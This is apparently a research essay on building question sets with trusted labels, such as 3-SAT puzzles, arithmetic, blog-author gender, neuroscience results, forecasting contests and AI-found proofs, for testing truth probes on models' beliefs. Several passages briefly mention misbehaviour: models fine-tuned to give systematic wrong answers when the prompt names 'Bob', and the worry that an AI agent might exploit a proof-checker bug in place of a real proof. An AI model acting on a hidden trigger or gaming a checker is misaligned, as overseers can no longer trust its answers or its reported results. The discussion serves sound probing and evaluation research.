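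*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves that several standard learning methods must fail at this task when the numbers are large enough. One is gradient descent with added noise, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. If the number of training steps and the precision grow only polynomially with the length of the input, the chance that the trained network does meaningfully better than always giving the same answer approaches zero as inputs get longer. The result covers numbers represented by their remainders when divided by many primes, or by their digits in a prime base, such as binary.

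These assumptions don't hold for language models, which usually read decimal digits, learn their own representation of each token and train with a different version of gradient descent. Pozdnyakov still expects them to fail. The theorem also concerns large numbers and learning from examples, so a language model might well get the sign right for small numbers by factoring them. Testing it on numbers of increasing size would show how large they can be before its accuracy drops.

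### Satisfiability puzzles

In a 3-SAT puzzle, each of n variables can be true or false. Each clause in a list names three variables or their negations, and it holds if at least one of the three is true. The solver must decide whether any choice of values makes every clause hold. As with factoring, a solution may or may not be apparent from the puzzle's statement. Checking a proposed set of values takes one pass through the list, but finding out whether any set works may take a long search.

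As the ratio of clauses to variables rises, random puzzles of this kind change abruptly from nearly all having a solution to almost none having one. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the change at a ratio of about 4.267. Well below or above that, a person can usually guess correctly whether a puzzle has a solution just by calculating its ratio. Near 4.267, about half of the puzzles have a solution, so the ratio no longer helps.

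The search is also hardest there. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) ran a standard solving program on puzzles with 75 variables and counted how many times it had to try a value for a variable. The median number of tries rose as the ratio increased, peaked at about 4.26, and then fell again.

The same study tested language models on puzzles that have no solution despite having few clauses per variable. Counting the clauses gives the wrong answer on these puzzles, so they are good for ruling out a candidate feature that tracks the count. The study used puzzles with up to 140 variables for OpenAI's o1, but o1 reasons before it answers, so its accuracy doesn't show what a single pass contains.

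For a single-pass sweep, the researcher can hold the ratio of clauses to variables near 4.27 and vary the number of variables. With five variables and 21 clauses, there are only 32 combinations to check, which a person can do on paper. With 20 variables and 85 clauses, there are about a million. The threshold is exact only for very large puzzles, so at these sizes it is better to generate many puzzles and keep equal numbers with and without a solution. A solving program labels each puzzle as solvable or unsolvable. When there is no solution, it can also write a proof for a separate program to check.

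Until October 2026, most computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve the worst 3-SAT puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved this, and OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. Neither result shows that the puzzles in a sweep are easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of values unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

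### Arithmetic without written reasoning

Arithmetic is a more promising family because models can do a fair amount of it in a single pass. Mallen and colleagues ran an early experiment with two levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned existing models into "quirky" ones that answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and made a systematic mistake when it named Bob. On addition problems, the mistake was to increase the first digit of the correct sum by one. Difficulty depended on the smaller of the two numbers being added. The quarter of questions where that number was smallest counted as easy, and the quarter where it was largest counted as hard.

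They fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how much of the performance gap it closed between a probe fitted to Bob's mistakes and one fitted to the truth. The best method closed 75% of this gap on average, including 88% for multiplication, 81% for addition and 49% for subtraction. Contrast-consistent search closed 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. This suggests using the easy levels of a sweep to find the candidates and the harder levels to choose between them.

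These questions wouldn't be deciding questions today. The numbers went no higher than 9,999, so anyone could add them on paper. Mallen and colleagues also warned against using their models' scores to measure human difficulty, and Bob's mistakes are an artificial substitute for human ones. But the experiment shows that a probe fitted to easy arithmetic can also work on harder arithmetic, even when the model gives a false answer.

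Recent models can solve much harder problems without writing anything down, but how many they solve depends on the prompt. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that irrelevant filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's single-pass score on competition problems from 45% to 51%, whereas earlier studies found no benefit in models released before 2024. A little filler can therefore shift the useful range of difficulties in a sweep.

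If GPT-6 Astra believes the correct answer on the 77% of such problems that it can solve and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 88.5% of yes/no statements about the answers. It would then take about 13 random labels to distinguish the model from people who can only guess at sight. To avoid memorised answers, a program can change the numbers in a published problem and calculate the new answer. This gives a large supply of fresh questions, but each template needs its own sweep.

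## Predicting recorded facts and later events

A researcher can get trusted labels from records, even for questions whose answers nobody can calculate. For example, a website may have the profile of the person who wrote an anonymous blog post. A later event can also supply the label if the researcher waits for it. Questions about records don't usually need a long search, so a model has a better chance of answering them correctly in a single pass than it does with the harder computation puzzles.

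People often fail at these questions because the evidence consists of many weak cues. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 55% of the time, independently of the others. A person who follows the majority of five cues will be right 59% of the time, while a network that uses 71 cues will be right 80% of the time. Finding the cues is also hard, since it takes about 780 labelled examples to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% cue from a useless one. Real cues overlap and differ in strength, but the example shows why a network trained on a lot of data has an advantage.

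Eye specialists didn't know how to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but a neural network learned to do it. In 2018, researchers at Google trained the network on photographs from about 284,000 patients, using labels from patient records. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Researchers at the University of British Columbia later examined what a similar network responded to, tested 14 possible differences between the sexes on new photographs, and confirmed five. They taught these five to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance and who improved significantly. As with AlphaZero's chess ideas, people may be able to learn from a model how to answer questions they can't answer today.

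### Who wrote the blog post

The best-documented example with a language model is the author-gender task, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Wen and colleagues took the posts and the bloggers' self-reported genders from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic collection from 2006. They wanted to study an ability that pretrained models already have, not improve it.

Five annotators from the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, judged every pair. They were right on 60% of the 100 test pairs. A Llama model that learned the task from the true labels was right on 80.5%. It reached 79.7% with labels it had generated itself, without any human answers, and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. Prompting it with the annotators' labels gave much lower accuracy than either.

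The label-free method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × Σ log P(label of example i, given all the other examples and their labels) − C

where C counts contradictions between labels and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can guess each label from the rest. If every label follows one concept that the model already has, such as "a man wrote this", the labels predict one another well. Giving every example the same label would also make them predictable, and the second term prevents that. In the author-gender task, the only contradiction to avoid was choosing post A over post B in one order and B over A in the other.

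The search starts with about eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, so that it doesn't get stuck too early. On a test of common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

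Since the method used no true labels and did almost as well as training on them, the model must have had most of this ability beforehand. The result is less informative about which candidate feature the method found. U is not defined in terms of truth, and a model's predictions of human guesses could also form a coherent set of labels. The 20-point gap between the model and the annotators makes it unlikely that the method found those predictions here. The poor result from prompting with the annotators' labels does not confirm this, because it has two possible explanations. The model may have imitated the annotators' guesses, or the labels may have been too noisy to show it what the task was, since the annotators did little better than chance on the training pairs.

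The method's success depends heavily on the concept. It failed on the poem task because the model had no reason to connect "better" with the hidden rule about the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

Self-reported labels contain mistakes. Suppose 3% of the bloggers gave the wrong gender. If both authors in a pair did so, the label is backwards. If only one did, the authors have the same gender and the label is effectively random. Together, these errors have the same effect as 3% wrong labels, so a model with a measured accuracy of 80% would really be right about 82% of the time. That difference is minor. Deliberate misreporting is a more awkward problem, because a man who poses as a woman online may write as people expect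 women to write, and the wrong label would then agree with the predicted human answer.

Memorisation is a bigger worry, because the corpus has been public for a long time and a model might have seen some of the posts alongside their authors' details. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's training data, and their evidence against contamination mostly concerns their other tasks. A new question set should therefore use posts written after the model's training ended, by people who give their details privately.

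### Whether a guess from cues is a belief

An author's gender helps to predict the next word, so a language model may represent it even if nobody asks about it. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* calls the ability to infer facts about a writer from their text "truesight", and proposes measuring how many such inferences a model's activations contain, including ones the model doesn't output. The method would use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a long list of features that are mostly zero. Features that stay active across one writer's texts on different subjects probably describe the writer. The proposal has no results yet.

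Even if the activations contain a feature for "a man wrote this", a truth probe may not find it. Given the statement "A man wrote post A and a woman wrote post B", the model has to compare the statement with what it inferred from the posts. It might represent each author's gender without making that comparison, as in the earlier example of the two playing cards. To test this, a researcher could fit a probe to unrelated statements, such as facts about geography, and run it on the blog statements. If the probe is right nearly 80% of the time, the model probably represents its guess in the same way as other beliefs. If only a probe fitted to blog posts works, that probe may be making the comparison itself by combining features of the authors.

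The model is also less confident in a guess of this kind than in a fact it knows. If it gives the true statement 0.8 and the false one 0.2, the confidence loss in contrast-consistent search is 0.04, compared with nearly zero for a fact it is sure of. An irrelevant feature with more extreme values would have a lower loss, so the candidates should come from a search on other questions, and the blog posts should be used only to choose between them.

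*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared how well people and models predicted the next word in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. People were consistently worse than even GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity, which is higher when a predictor gives the actual text a lower probability. Those models are tiny by today's standards, and developers have kept training their successors on the same task, so the gap has very probably grown.

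A researcher can produce a seemingly unlimited supply of trusted labels by hiding the next word of any new document and asking the model to choose between that word and a plausible alternative. But a candidate feature that tracks how likely a piece of text is would also get these questions right. A researcher who used only next-word questions could not distinguish that feature from the model's belief, and might well select it by mistake. The set also needs true statements that are unlikely as text, and false ones that sound natural.

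### Which result is real

Scientific experiments provide records that are harder to guess from wording alone. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. In each of its 200 test cases, the task was to choose between the original abstract and a version that neuroscientists had rewritten to change the result but keep the text coherent. The 171 human experts who passed the screening were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when counting only people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on a given question. The 15 language models tested averaged 81.4%.

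The experts and the models also found different questions hard. The average rank correlation between an individual model and the experts was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models, so the earlier formula's independence assumption is roughly right here. The formula gives about 64 as the number of random labels needed to distinguish the models' answers from an individual expert's.

Two checks make memorisation unlikely. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, though the earlier papers had more time to appear online as preprints. Luo and colleagues also compared how well a standard program compressed each text with how well each model predicted it. A passage that compresses badly but is easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. In a separate test, the models' accuracy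 fell sharply when they were given only the sentences containing the altered result, so they weren't just detecting clumsy editing.

The researchers counted whichever version had the lower perplexity as the model's answer, rather than asking the model which result was real. This method has the same weakness as next-word prediction. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did very well. This suggests that a high score doesn't require human-like reading, but it doesn't rule out a belief about which result is real, since reversed text contains the same information about neuroscience. To use BrainBench with a truth probe, a researcher would have to turn each case into a statement, such as "The drug improved recall", and test the model on it. Chat models did worse than the pretrained versions they came from, so results for one may not carry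 over to the other.

The models tested in BrainBench are now old. *SciPredict* (2026) is a broader test, with 405 tasks from studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Some leading models beat the human experts, though their accuracy was too low to guide laboratory work. The human experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. People's accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. In BrainBench, by contrast, both models and people were more accurate when they were more confident. Anyone who keeps only a model's confident answers therefore needs to check, on the question set they are using, that those answers are more accurate than the rest.

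### Which AI experiment will work

Experiments on AI systems are convenient because a researcher can run new ones and get the labels from a computer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead used published experiments. Each question described two research ideas, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored better on most of a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair had appeared after the model's training data ended. Sixteen students checked the automatically extracted labels in four rounds, and the error rate they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. A common error was treating higher scores as better on a measure where lower was better.

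The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. The model was right on 77% of the 1,585 test pairs. On a harder subset of 45 pairs about language models, it was right on 29 (64.4%), and the majority of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the human score to 60%. The subset is small, so the comparison with people is less decisive than it looks from the percentages. A 95% interval for the model's accuracy on the subset runs from about 50% to 77%.

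Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the paper treats as guessing. But the model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Independent random guesses would have scored 25% under that rule, so GPT-4.1 may already have had some ability at the task.

Fine-tuning on 6,000 labels could also have taught GPT-4.1 the skill. The same training raised GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the labels alone weren't enough, and GPT-4.1 must have contributed better reasoning or more recent knowledge. We still don't know whether GPT-4.1 had a belief about each pair before fine-tuning. If it didn't, we would have to probe the fine-tuned model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat much larger ones at comparing research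 ideas.

Papers usually compare a new method with older ones and report that the new one won, so a model might do well by following a superficial rule such as "choose the newer idea". Wen, Si and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't mislead it much either. The system was also 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas that people had implemented for another study, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

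The most recent test asks models to predict actual scores. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started with working programs for eight past machine learning competitions. AI models proposed 288 changes to these programs, implemented them and measured the results. Five models then read each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the changes, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78% and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. Opus's predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

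These questions are attractive because the labels are new and come from measurements, and anyone can produce more. There was no human baseline, so the questions still lack evidence for the third condition. The design may also allow a shortcut. The researchers told the models to aim half of their proposed changes at improving the score and half at worsening it, and a change's description may reveal its aim. Many changes had the opposite of their intended effect, but a question set should still include the rule "the change has its intended effect" among the simple rules that the model has to beat. It should also leave out very small changes, where the result may depend on how the data happened to be divided.

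All the main results came from models using their maximum amount of reasoning. With the least reasoning, Opus's predictions still accounted for 35% of the variation, down from 49%, and Astra's accounted for 28%, down from 38%. That is encouraging for finding the answer in a single pass, although the lowest setting isn't the same as no reasoning. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on over 2,600 experimental records and found that knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predictions and results by 0.27.

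In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o read the same background material about 100 advances in AI and predicted what had happened. People answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it is a good reason to measure human accuracy on the questions in the set, even when people have done badly on similar ones.

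### Records of what people think

Some records are unsuitable because they contain human judgements. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested people and models on research pitches in management, with four possible grades. A small model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on traces of institutions' past decisions, got 59.2% right. The majority vote of a panel of experts got 41.6%, and 11 leading models without fine-tuning averaged 31.1%. The fine-tuned model's lead over the experts is large enough to be useful. But a label based on an institution's verdict records what some people thought of the pitch, so a candidate could match it by predicting their opinions, even if those opinions were wrong about the research.

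The labels in a social science experiment may be people's survey answers, but the effect being predicted, such as whether reading a certain message changed those answers, is a measured fact. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative sample of Americans under each condition, and the difference between conditions was its predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The accuracy held up for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, though the predicted effects were too large.

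But human forecasters did about as well, so most of these experiments would make poor deciding questions. A researcher could still look for experiments whose results surprised the forecasters, as long as they don't choose them using the same labels they later use to decide between the candidates.

### Events that have not happened yet

The outcome of an event that happens after training can't have leaked into the training data, as an existing record may have. Epoch AI makes this point about ForecastBench, a test in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. However, the researcher may have to wait weeks or months for the label.

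The usual standard of human skill is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model on ForecastBench. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting site Metaculus and others, superforecasters scored 0.081.

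By July 2026, the difference had largely disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on an old human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats.

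Metaculus avoids the problem by giving the same questions at the same time to AI systems and to experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. *FutureEval spring results* describes a team of ten Pros who answered 99 of that season's 297 questions and competed with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score relative to the Pros in each season compared so far, where zero means that the two did equally well.

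| Season | Bots' score relative to the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). Pros still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot was first on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. General models such as Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

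If the model and the best forecasters are equally accurate, forecasting questions can't rule out the answer predicted for those forecasters. They can still rule out the answer predicted for the public, since the median member of the public had already fallen to 22nd place on ForecastBench by October 2025.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecaster sees the current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. On these questions, the model's belief is nearly the same as a published human estimate. Even where the two differ, the outcome of one question is little evidence about which is better. If the price is 60% and the model correctly believes the probability is 70%, it takes about 210 resolved questions on average to reach odds of 99 to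 1 in favor of the model's belief.

The other ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from databases of, for example, economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. AI systems have a clearer lead on these. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early version of the results. These questions are also the better choice because labelling them takes no human judgement and a program can produce thousands of them.

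Questions about AI itself are a worse choice, because an outcome that surprises the model and people equally can't distinguish between the two candidates. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

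Most of the systems in these contests search for news, write out their reasoning and combine many forecasts, rather than answering in a single pass. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the successful bots in one tournament averaged about 28 calls to a language model per question. In one live test, removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. Researchers would therefore have to apply a truth probe after the model had processed the relevant articles. Those articles often include other people's predictions, which researchers should remove while keeping the facts.

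Researchers can avoid the wait by asking a model whose training data ended some months ago about events that have happened since. The labels are available immediately, and the model's weights can't contain them if the stated cutoff date is right. Models are bad at pretending not to know an outcome, so telling a newer model to do this is no substitute. If the model can search, an article with the wrong date can reveal the answer, so saved copies of articles from before the event are safer than a live search engine.

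The wording can also affect a probe's output. When the model reads "Unemployment will rise in March", no available evidence settles whether it is true, and a probe fitted to statements about the present may not work the same way on it. If March is over, the statement can be reworded as "Unemployment rose in March", which requires the same guess but has a more familiar form. It makes sense to try both wordings and check that they give similar answers.

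## Open research problems that AI has solved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which its AI system solved 372 research problems that no person had been able to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported the release in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The system solved under 10% of the problems it tried, so it must have tried more than 3,700.

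When AI solves an open research problem, a formal proof supplies the trusted label, and no specialist could have looked up the answer. But people often expect the right answer long before anyone can prove it, so only some solved problems provide questions that a model can answer but humans cannot.

### How a proof checker supplies the label

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for any s above 1 and extends to all complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below a given size stays close to a known approximation.

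On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

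Nobody had to understand the argument to confirm the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
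4. Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check takes little computing time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64.

Using several proof checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

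The third check matters most to question writers, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement gives the wrong label. Szeider examined OpenAI's work on 3-SAT and found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a weaker bound than the paper. The question should therefore use the wording of the Lean statement rather than that of the announcement.

### Theorems that people already expected

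In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. The permanent differs from the determinant only in the signs of its terms. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a 50×50 matrix in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take around 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

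For over forty years, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an n×n matrix takes more than about n² log n steps, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof splits into two cases, one using the rank of a matrix and the other using diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object to differ from everything on a list.

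OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*), and OpenAI's has 440,000 lines. Even here, a question about the permanent needs to specify the number system. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

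Both theorems are poor deciding questions because experts already expected them to be true. Riemann himself thought his hypothesis very likely, and most mathematicians came to agree. Complexity theorists had long treated VP ≠ VNP as an easier problem to solve before P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of finding them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that he was once 97% confident of P ≠ NP. If the probability of VP ≠ VNP were 97% in the predicted answer of experts and 99% in the model's belief, it would take about 225 such theorems to move even odds between the two to 99 to 1.

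### Results that surprised the experts

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was a much better candidate. It is the precise form of the belief about 3-SAT mentioned earlier, that the hardest puzzles with n variables take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, held that for similar puzzles with longer clauses, no method can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that computer scientists had used these assumptions to derive many other results about how hard problems are. When OpenAI and Anthropic disproved ETH in October 2026, they also disproved SETH, which implies ETH.

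In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed SETH and the unique games conjecture, which says that certain constraint puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident of these assumptions but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI systems proved the unique games conjecture and refuted SETH within a month.

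If the predicted expert answer gave each assumption an 80% chance of being true, and the model's belief gave the correct answer 90%, three labels like the one on SETH would count as much as about 38 like the one on unique games.

ETH and SETH should count as one question, because a model that believes ETH is false can infer that SETH is false too. Marking every consequence of ETH or SETH as false to generate more labels would also be a mistake. For example, SETH implies that no program can calculate the edit distance between two texts (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) in much less than quadratic time. Without SETH, that argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true, so the statement has no trusted label until someone settles it separately.

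The label has to come from the proof, because running the new algorithm wouldn't confirm the answer either. On any input that a computer could store, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search.

AI has also refuted a famous conjecture in geometry. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a square grid. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements that do. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to this standard. Someone who knew only the conjecture and its author would probably have expected it to be true, so the label "false" is strong evidence against a candidate feature that tracks that expectation.

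Experts' views can be hard to establish even for a famous problem. OpenAI proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. The effort began on 1 September, and the company announced the result a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already been making progress with Alpöge on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Researchers who were trying to construct singularities presumably thought that they might exist. Those few specialists could therefore have predicted the right answer while other mathematicians were undecided. A question set needs forecasts from both groups before it can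 count either group as wrong on this problem.

### A value that people did not guess

A question with many plausible answers can provide more evidence than a yes/no question. Multiplying two n×n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. For decades, mathematicians have searched for the smallest exponent that can replace the 3, and many thought it would be 2.

*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), by Bill Gasarch on Computational Complexity, describes rapid progress on matrix multiplication. In August, Google DeepMind lowered the best known exponent to 2.37117. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that any method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n×n matrices, so the exponent for such methods is exactly 2.25. Gasarch had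 considered that 2.25 might be the best possible, but he had never considered that anyone would prove it.

Suppose a researcher had asked about this in September with six options: 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.25, 2.3 and 7/3. Suppose the predicted expert answer gave 70% to 2 and 6% to each of the others, while the model's belief gave 90% to 2.25. A label of 2.25 would then multiply the odds in favour of the belief over the predicted expert answer by 0.9/0.06 = 15. To use the question with a truth probe, the researcher would turn each option into a statement, run every candidate feature on all six statements, and rescale each candidate's values to sum to one.

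The wrong options have to look as natural as the right one. Gasarch thought 2.37117 was too ugly to be the final answer and 2.25 was neat enough. If the other options had been numbers such as 2.2618, a candidate that preferred simple fractions would have found the answer without knowing anything about matrices. The date also matters, because 2.25 was an obvious guess after OpenAI's October result. Gasarch planned to lean towards it if nobody improved on it within 35 days.

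### Whether the model held the answer beforehand

A surprising result is useful with a single-pass probe only if the model gave it a high probability before doing the work, and there is some reason to doubt that models usually do. In August 2026, while working on a request about the Riemann hypothesis, Claude proved a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first. If models learn what is likely from mathematicians' writing, they will tend to give a high probability to conjectures that mathematicians believe. The two candidates may then initially agree on the questions that would best separate them.

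According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words. That amount of reasoning doesn't settle whether a model would have given the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) a low probability before it wrote anything. It might have, because finding a proof takes far more work than having a correct hunch. Mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis for generations without being able to prove it.

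An experiment could measure this directly:

1. Take a model whose training ended before anyone published the result, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Find the candidate features using other questions.
3. Run each candidate on the bare statement, such as "Some algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time", and on its negation.
4. Let the model work on the problem. Then run the candidates on the same statement after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning, leaving out sentences that state the conclusion.
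5. Repeat the procedure on conjectures that turned out as experts expected.

| Value for the bare statement | Value after the reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | The model expected the result before it had a proof |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | The model changed its belief as it worked, or the candidate tracks what the text above it argues |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The candidate tracks experts' earlier opinion, or the model didn't accept its own argument |

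Reasoning that contains a mistake the model can detect, as described earlier, would help distinguish between the two explanations in the middle row. Another difficulty is that very long reasoning may not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The model then has to work from notes, which may state the conclusion outright.

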